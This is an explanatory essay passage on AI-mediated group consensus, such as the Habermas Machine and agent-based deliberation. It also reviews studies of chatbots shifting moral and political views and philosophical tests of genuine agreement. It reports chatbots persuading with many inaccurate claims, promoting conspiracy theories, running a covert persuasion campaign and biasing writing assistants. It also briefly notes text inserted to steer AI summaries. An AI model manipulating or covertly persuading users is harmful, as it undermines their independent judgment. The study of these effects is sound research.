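The human mediators were ordinary participants, one in each of 75 groups, who had some training and could earn a bonus for a popular statement. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions. The 56% therefore shows that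 the machine wrote somewhat more popular statements than amateurs did, but it does not measure whether opponents had moved closer together.

If the percentages in the table's third and fourth rows are both right, then at least 27% of the time people preferred the group's text to their own while reporting no change of view. In those cases, the group's text was probably a better wording of what they already thought.

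Opinions did change in some groups. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement would therefore rise by an average of eight points if one person changed sides in one out of every five such groups.

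To test whether the machine's statements caused the rise in agreement, the researchers had another 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions without any group statement. Agreement in these groups did not change, which is good evidence that seeing other people's opinions was not enough to raise it. However, these groups also skipped the critiques, so they had less reason to think hard about the issue. An exploratory analysis partly addresses this problem by showing that opinions also converged in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which had no critiques either.

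It is less clear why a group statement moves people. They may find its reasons convincing, or they may move towards it because they believe it is what everyone else thinks. The researchers found no sign that people moved further towards the majority view when more of the statements they saw leaned towards it. A more direct test would give everyone the same text, telling half that it was the group's view and half that one stranger had written it.

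### Minority critiques and the virtual assembly

The researchers also estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. They used software to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then calculated how far the minority's opinions shifted the statement towards the minority's end. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statement and rose to 0.36 after the critiques. These weights are rough, because the position of people's texts on the line explained only 41% of the variation in their ratings of the issue.

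The critiques do seem to have improved the statements. In a separate experiment with 245 people, everyone wrote critiques but the system used them for only some of the new drafts, and people preferred the drafts that used them. Although the text moved towards the minority view, people tended to move towards the majority view. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

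For a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, the researchers recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. The participants met online for three one-hour sessions and heard from no experts. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The evidence that opinions shifted in a common direction was clear on two of the nine questions and weaker on three.

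If the language model had a political slant, it could push every group the same way. Groups that saw more statements on one side of an issue were not clearly more likely to move to that side, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule out a small effect. The assembly study also compared the same people's views before and after, so some of the shift may have come from spending an hour thinking about the questions.

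### Whether this is deliberation

Several critics argue that the system leaves out the most important part of deliberation. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), points out that participants only write opinions and evaluate statements, and always do so alone. They never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, adds in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the experiments did not measure whether people came to respect or trust their opponents. Sætra argues that without this measurement, it is hard to tell whether the machine supports democracy or creates an "illusion of consensus".

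In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy that people build face to face, but they add that people who never meet have less reason to hide what they think. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of coercion, but not against the complaint that nobody had to give reasons to an opponent. Participants can object to a draft in the critique stage, but they receive another draft in response rather than an argument.

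Another dispute concerns Habermas's own view of consensus. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, warns that using AI to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the resulting agreement. As Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas thought that people who argue honestly must be open to agreeing, but he did not want discussion to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández makes the same point and notes that in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". On this reading, a discussion may go well even if it ends in disagreement. The machine always returns a winning statement, so the process cannot end with its users finding that their positions are irreconcilable.

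Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be what they deeply believe. A statement could report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and members could then vote or negotiate on the rest. This is a good answer to the claim that the system must force a shared position on people, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret. Someone who opposes higher wages can honestly endorse "most of us want higher wages, but some of us worry about jobs", because it describes the group correctly.

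Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people report their views sincerely. A participant who learns how it works might exaggerate to pull the statement in one direction, and the team calls for tests of how much difference this makes. Someone might also insert text designed to steer an AI-written summary, a risk researchers examined in October 2026.

### How a vague statement can win

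The vagueness objection is that a system rewarded for endorsement will learn to write statements too vague for anyone to reject. Suppose the minimum wage is £12 an hour and five people discuss whether to raise it. They rank three statements: "the minimum wage should be £15", "the minimum wage should stay at £12" and "wages should be fair".

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
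|---|---|---|---|
| Two | £15 | Fair | £12 |
| Two | £12 | Fair | £15 |
| One | Fair | £15 | £12 |

Three of the five prefer "fair" to £15, and three prefer it to £12, so "fair" wins under the Schulze method even though only one person ranks it first. If all five would endorse "fair", three would endorse £15 and two would endorse £12, the endorsement rates are 100%, 60% and 40%. If a reward model predicted these rankings correctly, the machine would select "fair" before anyone had seen the other two statements.

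Suppose a café pays its staff £13 an hour. The two people who want £15 think this is unfair, the two who want £12 think it is fair, and the fifth cannot say. The group is as divided as it was before the discussion. The five have agreed on wording without agreeing on what it requires, as governments did when they accepted Article 29 of the Universal Declaration.

Tessler and colleagues concede that using the system with large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. People could inspect the text at every stage. But each stage would again select for endorsement, so a specific proposal in one table's statement might be dropped at the next stage. Nobody has yet shown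 that the method avoids this.

### Measuring ambiguity

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements really do win more support. Their measure, called DELTA, treats a text as ambiguous if people disagree about how it applies to particular cases. Raters say whether the text permits each case and whether it prohibits it. An answer counts as 1 if the text permits the case, 0 if it prohibits it, and 0.5 if the rater says that it does neither. With m as the average answer:

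disagreement on one case = 4 × m × (1 − m)

The DELTA score is the average disagreement over all the cases, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for the greatest possible disagreement. In the café case, the five answers to "wages should be fair" are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. Their average is 0.5, so disagreement is 1. If the only other case is a factory that pays £4 an hour, which all five consider unfair, disagreement there is 0 and the statement's DELTA score is 0.5. The £15 statement scores 0, because even people who oppose it can see that it rules out both wages.

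Asking people about dozens of cases is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version in which language models invent the cases and simulate the raters. They checked it against Americans who applied 20 university speech policies to 20 real campus controversies. The simulated scores had a moderate correlation of 0.48 with the human ones. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well.

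They then applied the simulated version to four Polis consultations, one on Uber in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous statements did not get significantly more support from both opinion groups in any of them. They also scored about 70 machine-written statements for ambiguity on each of eight questions from the Habermas Machine experiments, using only groups that had disagreed at the start. As ambiguity increased, fewer people strongly agreed and more agreed slightly or were neutral, while the share who disagreed changed little.

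These results count against the idea that vagueness reliably increases endorsement. The wages example ignores that real people can mark a statement down for dodging the question. But the test could easily have missed a modest effect. With a measure this noisy, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and support would appear as only about 0.14. Dong and colleagues did not check the simulated scores against human raters for either the Polis or the Habermas Machine statements, and they did not adjust for differences in length. All the machine's statements had also already won a simulated election. If the system had discarded unpopular drafts, both vague and specific, the remaining vague and specific statements would look about equally popular.

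Even if vagueness does not raise endorsement, endorsement of a vague statement is still weaker evidence of agreement. Given the drop in strong agreement, a simple precaution would be to report "strongly agree" separately from "slightly agree", because a single endorsement rate combines them and hides most of the change.

### Agents that deliberate for their users

The 2024 system ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and needed people to write, rank and criticise. Newer projects give more of that work to AI agents. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It periodically checks the open discussions and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, writing an opinion and ranking the candidate statements. Agents can also write candidates,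 and the Schulze method again picks the winner. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the comparison suggests that agents were partly supplying a language model's usual answer in place of their users' views. If so, many agents together would contribute only a few independent opinions.

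Users could correct anything their agent had written, and the site emailed them an example to review each week. Only eight of the 91 users with an agent hosted on the site ever revised an opinion. As with states that stand aside in a consensus vote, the record does not show which of the others approved and which never looked. The site also places each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent next updates that ranking, so a winner can depend partly on preferences that nobody has expressed.

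Low and colleagues also found a tension between statements that agents would recognise as theirs and statements that a policymaker could use. They compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten discussions, with two language models as judges. The site's own method did best on recognition, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for usefulness, where 2 means a direction without specifics. A single instruction to be specific raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how well the specific statement reflected the agents' views. One preferred it to a plain AI summary on this measure only 26% of the time, and the other 87%. No people rated the statements, so it is still unclear how much recognition a group has to give up to get a specific proposal.

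### When a draft reveals existing agreement

A drafted statement can reveal agreement that a group already had only if it depends on what the members thought beforehand. In a 2022 study of the system's predecessor, Michiel Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting, and those members were more likely to disagree with the result. This suggests that the drafts reflected the particular people in the group. A stricter check would be to show a group a statement drafted for another group on the same question. If members endorsed it as strongly as their own group's statement, its appeal would depend little on whose opinions went into it.

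The members' positions also have to stay the same for their endorsements to show agreement that already existed. If people who opposed a policy endorse a statement in favour of it and report a new position afterwards, the process has changed their minds, perhaps for good reasons. Researchers can separate existing agreement from changed minds by asking for positions before anyone sees a draft, as the 2024 experiments did, and counting endorsements only from people whose positions did not change.

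Each part of the statement needs support in what people wrote. Zaghouani proposes tracing every clause to the contributions behind it, then removing those contributions and generating the clause again to see whether it changes. The proposal would also choose statements by how well they cover different views, not just by endorsement, and penalise them for leaving out important critiques. The design is still untested, but a group could do a simpler version by hand, with each member marking any sentence that goes beyond what they said.

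Finally, members have to mean the same thing by the statement. In the café case, the five people all endorsed "wages should be fair" but meant different things by it. If they had instead endorsed "nobody should earn less than £12 an hour", and all five had written something compatible with that before the machine produced a draft, the statement would have expressed a minimum they already shared, even though two of them wanted more.

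## Chatbots that move moral and political views

A chatbot that argues with people one at a time can change their positions, whereas people can endorse a statement from the Habermas Machine without changing theirs. Any agreement that results from the chatbot's arguments will be sincere. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots that argued from rival moral theories, and each moved the people who talked to it towards its own theory.

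Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. One argued from deontology, which holds that morality means following rules such as "do not torture", even when breaking them would do more good. The other argued from utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much well-being they produce overall. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and gave a final judgment after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

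### Separating two moral leanings

A single answer to a dilemma reveals little about a person's moral leanings. Someone who refuses to torture a suspect to find a bomb may care a lot about the rule against torture, or very little about the people the bomb would kill. Lyu and colleagues addressed this with process dissociation, a method the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013.

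Ten of the dilemmas set the theories against each other, as the bomb case does. The other ten describe similar harms that would achieve much less, such as torturing a suspect to find a stolen bicycle, so both theories say no. People who care about outcomes will reject the harm more often when it achieves little. The method therefore calculates two scores:

outcome leaning = share of harms rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict

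rule leaning = share of harms rejected when the theories conflict / (1 − outcome leaning)

The second formula assumes that outcomes determine some of a person's answers, and measures how often the person rejects harm in the rest. It can't be calculated for anyone whose outcome leaning is 1, because it would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore excluded five such people from their two experiments. The table shows how the scores work for an invented participant.

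| | Harms rejected when the theories agree | Harms rejected when they conflict | Outcome leaning | Rule leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any discussion | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| After moving towards rules | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| After moving towards outcomes | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The real participants moved in much the same way. Their average scores are below, on a standardised scale where zero is roughly the average for the whole experiment.

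| Leaning | Chatbot | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule | Outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Researchers often report such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 on rule leaning and 0.98 on outcome leaning. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.90 means the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each gap remained.

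Both groups took the same test three times, so repetition cannot explain these gaps. But the participants were tested on the dilemmas they had discussed, and may have remembered their conclusions about particular cases without adopting a theory. Testing them on new dilemmas would show whether they had adopted one. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 did not finish all three rounds. If people who found their chatbot unconvincing were more likely to leave, the results overstate its influence.

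### Agreement on either of two theories

Suppose a government gave every citizen the rule-based chatbot, then polled them on whether torture is always wrong. Support for an absolute ban would probably rise. If it had handed out the outcome-based chatbot instead, support would probably fall, and officials could cite either result as moral convergence. Because this method can produce agreement on either of two rival theories, the agreement is not evidence for the theory it favors, and the likelihood ratio of the poll result would be close to 1.

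The rule-based chatbot raised rule leaning by 0.83, almost exactly as much as the outcome-based chatbot raised outcome leaning (0.84). If one theory were sound, and its soundness made people easier to convince, its chatbot should have had a larger effect. However, an experiment with 124 people could miss a modest difference.

Participants may still have learned something from the chatbots. A philosophy student who reads Kant in the autumn and Mill in the spring may move towards each in turn and learn from both. Neither chatbot in this experiment significantly reduced the leaning it argued against, so each may have given people a new consideration without making them forget an old one. Some participants may have become better moral thinkers. But a count of which theory they ended up favouring would still depend on which chatbot they had met. Lyu and colleagues did not let people question both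 chatbots before measuring where they settled, and that test would be more informative.

### From dilemmas to policies

In a second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas with the rule-based chatbot, with the outcome-based one, or alone. They then rated 11 policies as if their local government were considering them. The policies included free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private guns and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had not been told to discuss any of them.

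The rule-based chatbot made participants lean more toward rules, and this shift lowered their agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The estimated drops in agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot made participants lean more toward outcomes, but this shift had no clear effect on support for any policy.

People with a stronger leaning towards rules turned against both abortion rights and gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing would rather leave things as they are than approve a change that might be wrong. A study could test this explanation by asking some people about introducing the death penalty and others about abolishing it.

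The evidence is weaker for policies than for dilemmas. Each policy estimate multiplies the chatbot's effect on rule leaning by the link between rule leaning and opposition to the policy. Part of that link may have existed before anyone used a chatbot. Such an estimate can be statistically significant even when the groups' average policy ratings hardly differ.

### Stricter or more lenient on request

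In a smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One was a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tasted awful. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to raise or lower the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs.

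When a participant's first rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, and the average rating in this group rose from 3.2 to 4.4. When the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, and the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes were still present two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the one that made small talk. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of its influence, although the researchers do not seem to have asked them directly whether it had tried to change their minds.

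The design has a weakness that could produce similar results without any persuasion. Suppose a person's settled rating of the rude husband is 6, but their answers vary by a point from day to day. If they say 7 today, their next answer will probably be lower, an effect called regression to the mean. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, it pushed them in the direction they would tend to move anyway.

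To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at high and low ratings of acts the chatbot had not discussed. These did not change significantly within the session, so the immediate effect is probably real. But by the follow-up, the high ratings had fallen without any persuasion, which makes the lasting effect less certain. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have avoided the problem. The sample was also small, and only 26 people contributed to the result on strictness.

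Chatbots can push people in opposite directions while presenting the same facts. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 336 Americans the same information about defence spending through a chatbot that either presented it neutrally or framed it to favour cuts or increases. On average, preferences moved in the direction of the framing. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases.

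### More claims and less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive. Across 707 political issues, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

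Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point to the effect on average, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter's weaknesses. Post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, mattered much more and raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, while the instructions in the prompt raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Asking the model to frame its case around the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

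Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the methods that produced more claims tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model and method would have an effect of 15.9 points and produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

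The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade significantly more people. A model pushed to supply more facts may run out of good ones. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained.

### Champion debaters at the same speed

In June 2026 some of the same researchers released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses for persuading people. The AI systems still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

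The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words and began them within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether this mattered, the researchers held some AI replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under these limits, the AI systems' claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and they did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Because the experiment limited length and speed together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

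The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So a poll on the day of the conversation would have recorded a large shift in opinion, most of which was gone within a year.

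### Information or manipulation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to avoid that process. Much of what chatbots do looks like persuasion in this sense, because they rely on evidence more than psychological tricks. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of their claims were accurate.

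The best example is a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who reported that GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot replied to the specific evidence each person gave. Someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked after learning what is wrong with their evidence has changed their mind for a good reason.

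However, the same method can make people believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. Almost all the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

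| Chatbot | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot misled people about as easily as it informed them. With it, the chatbot promoted the theories much less effectively but debunked them about as well. So requiring accuracy can make persuasion depend more on the truth. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims of the first, people ended up believing the theory less than they had before the first conversation.

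The accurate chatbot still increased belief in theories that were mostly false. It could mention suspicious facts and leave out the ordinary explanation for them. Fact-checking each sentence would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the chatbot's choice of which facts to include.

Reasons may also arrive too fast for people to check, even if they could inspect each one in principle. In the debater study, 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation amounted to more than two a minute. The proportion of false claims had almost no connection with whether people felt their partner had lied, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

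Moral arguments are less exposed to this objection. A reader doesn't need to look anything up to consider whether torture is wrong regardless of its results, and neither of Lyu and colleagues' chatbots needed to lie to make its case. But each participant heard the case for only one theory, like the audience for the film about caged hens. Calling that manipulation seems too strong, since a sermon or a party leaflet is also one-sided. Still, agreement reached after hearing one side is weak evidence for the view, even if everything said was true and the listeners were sincere.

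### Persuasion in everyday use

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a topic that researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built an assistant that 3,160 American voters used for their own everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.

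The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, with a different group, moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about one percentage point in the hidden campaign and 21 points in the open conversation. The hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade. Four in ten of its targets never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Those who did see it mentioned usually got a few sentences in a conversation about something else. Unlike the participants in Hong Kong, the campaign's targets were somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them.

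This result makes it unlikely that today's chatbots are secretly changing most people's politics through ordinary conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of such influence outside experiments. The result is less informative about what happens when people ask a chatbot for help with a moral or political question, because the chatbot then doesn't need to create an opportunity to persuade them.

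Writing assistants can influence users' views on subjects the users have already chosen. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and these suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

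In later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that biased autocomplete also moved participants' views towards the assistant's position (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). The topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the effect.

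This could mislead anyone who reads responses to a public consultation. An official might compare people's written reasons with their tick-box answers and treat a match as a sign of sincerity. If an assistant has influenced both, they will match and the respondents will be sincere, so the comparison won't reveal the influence. Philip Morris's tool for drafting consultation responses allegedly added arguments that its users had not selected. These experiments suggest that some users of such a tool might come to believe those arguments.

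### Many people and a few models

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that a biased model used by large numbers of people could sway an entire population. A small bias can matter more in a chatbot than in human advisers, because the biases of many different advisers partly cancel out, while one chatbot's bias pushes all its users the same way. Suppose a country is evenly split on euthanasia and 40% of its people consult a chatbot that raises support among its users from 50% to 60%. That one chatbot would raise national support to 54%.

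Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Let s be the share of variation in people's errors that comes from the chatbot they use, k the number of equally popular models, and c the correlation between different models' errors. If everything else about people's errors is independent, then:

average correlation between two people's errors = s × (1/k + (1 − 1/k) × c)

If s is 0.1 and everyone uses one model, the correlation is 0.1, and any number of people counts as at most ten independent voices. Five unrelated models would raise that limit to 50, but five models correlated at 0.391, the average Kohli found on a language task, would raise it only to about 20.

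Relying on a shared model can make a group worse at judging even if it makes each member better. In the ideal case of Condorcet's theorem, 1,001 independent people who are each right 60% of the time will almost always produce a correct majority. If they all follow a model that is right 90% of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is wrong 10% of the time. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* cites Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's similar finding that widespread reliance on one algorithm can lower the quality of collective decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people using it.

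People who use the same model can get different answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) describes a test in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions about the midterm elections, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. According to the paper's title, the answer "depends on who's asking". Personalisation may reduce the pull towards one view, but it could also reinforce what each user already thinks.

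Similar wording can also make people's ideas look more alike than they are. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined code submitted to contests between 2019 and 2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no sign that the programmers' approaches had converged. Moral opinions could differ from code in this respect, so researchers would need to compare people's reasons and their verdicts on particular cases as well as their phrasing.

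Outsiders would struggle to trace a shift in public opinion back to a model. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the main AI companies know little about how the companies choose their chatbots' settings or how often they change them. A company could update its assistant to favour rules slightly over outcomes, and pollsters might later report the result as a change in the nation's values.

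### When persuaders compete

Competition could reduce these dangers, because each side has a reason to point out what the other omitted. Someone who hears the rule-based chatbot's case against torture and then the outcome-based chatbot's reply is more likely to notice a weak argument than someone who hears only one. If people still moved mostly towards one theory after hearing both, that would be better evidence for that theory than either chatbot's success alone.

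This benefit depends on the same people hearing both sides. Suppose two equally good chatbots argue opposite sides, each moving a listener ten points, and the effects cancel out for anyone who hears both. If 60% of people hear only side A, 20% hear only side B and 20% hear both, average opinion moves four points towards A. The side with the larger budget or the more popular app can gain support this way even if its arguments are no better. If both sides make dozens of claims in a few minutes, people who hear both may also have twice as much to check.

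Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage when people pass on what they have heard. Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write social media posts and say how likely they would be to share them. Conversations against a conspiracy theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while conversations in favour had little effect on their willingness to share. The posts were never published. The result also concerns factual claims, which people may be embarrassed to get wrong, and moral claims carry less of that risk.

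Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI suppliers could influence the outcome of a debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. This could decide the contest even if both sides have equally good AI. Models already differ in what they will argue for. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, three usually complied, while GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations. Refusing to argue for a false claim about the moon landings protects the user. But if every major supplier also refused to argue for one side of an unsettled moral question, such as whether to legalise euthanasia, opinion would probably move towards the other side, and nobody would learn how persuasive the missing arguments would have been.

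## Tests for telling earned from engineered agreement

A one-sided chatbot can produce sincere agreement, so sincerity alone doesn't make agreement count in favour of a view. Philosophers have long argued about what else is needed, and some distrust consensus altogether. Their arguments suggest six tests that readers can apply to any reported majority, though each sometimes gives the wrong answer.

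### Agreement and truce

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, sets four conditions for trusting the result of a discussion. It excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, and everyone has an equal chance to contribute. Participants mean what they say, and they are free from coercion, so they say yes or no only because of the better reasons. Habermas thinks that anyone who argues in earnest already assumes these conditions. For example, it would be odd to claim to have convinced a meeting after excluding everyone who objected.

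On this account, a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in such a discussion, knowing the consequences for each person if everybody obeyed it. No actual vote can prove that a rule meets this standard, because someone may later raise a new objection.

Habermas also distinguishes agreement from a contract that each side signs for its own benefit. Suppose two farmers share a river and settle on a limit to how much water each takes. They agree in Habermas's sense if they accept the limit because it is fair to both. If each accepts it only because a lawsuit would cost more, they have a contract, even though the document would look the same.

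For Habermas, agreement reached under the right conditions helps to make a moral rule valid, whereas agreement on a factual claim, such as the age of a rock, is only evidence that the claim is true. A reader who rejects this view of moral rules can still use the four conditions to judge how much an agreement is worth as evidence.

John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) distinguishes an overlapping consensus, which the parties support on moral grounds, from a modus vivendi, a truce that each party keeps because it would lose too much by breaking it. His example of a modus vivendi was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should uphold the true faith, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. Rawls's test is whether the agreement would survive a shift in power. Historians can sometimes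 check this by looking at what a group did after it became dominant.

John Stuart Mill cared more about whether a view had faced its critics. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise his three reasons for hearing opponents: the opponents may be right, they may have part of the truth, and even if they are entirely wrong, answering them helps people understand their own view. Mill also wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them. He did not want disagreement to last forever, and he expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved. He thought teachers would then have to find a substitute for real opponents.

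### When a consensus indicates knowledge

Tucker (2004), in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge*, argues that a consensus among experts is a sign of knowledge when the group is uncoerced, heterogeneous and large enough. Soviet biologists risked being sent to the Gulag if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation, so their agreement with it was not a sign of knowledge. A group is heterogeneous in this sense if its members share no interest, ideology or bias that could explain their agreement instead.

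The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that different biases can happen to favour the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and three separate influences favoured that theory. A prominent researcher appeared to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory under which one course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids.

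Miller proposes three conditions: the experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claim they accept, several kinds of evidence must appear to support that claim, and the group must be socially diverse. He illustrates the need for diversity with an imagined consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. The evidence seems varied because it includes both population studies and chemical analysis, but tobacco companies paid for all of it.

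Experts can also stage a consensus. In 1956 leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe radiation doses when they issued a joint report for the US National Academy of Sciences. According to research by John Beatty that Miller cites, they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. Miller calls this kind of agreement non-cognitive because people would probably have reached it whether or not the view was true, which is close to the definition of engineered agreement.

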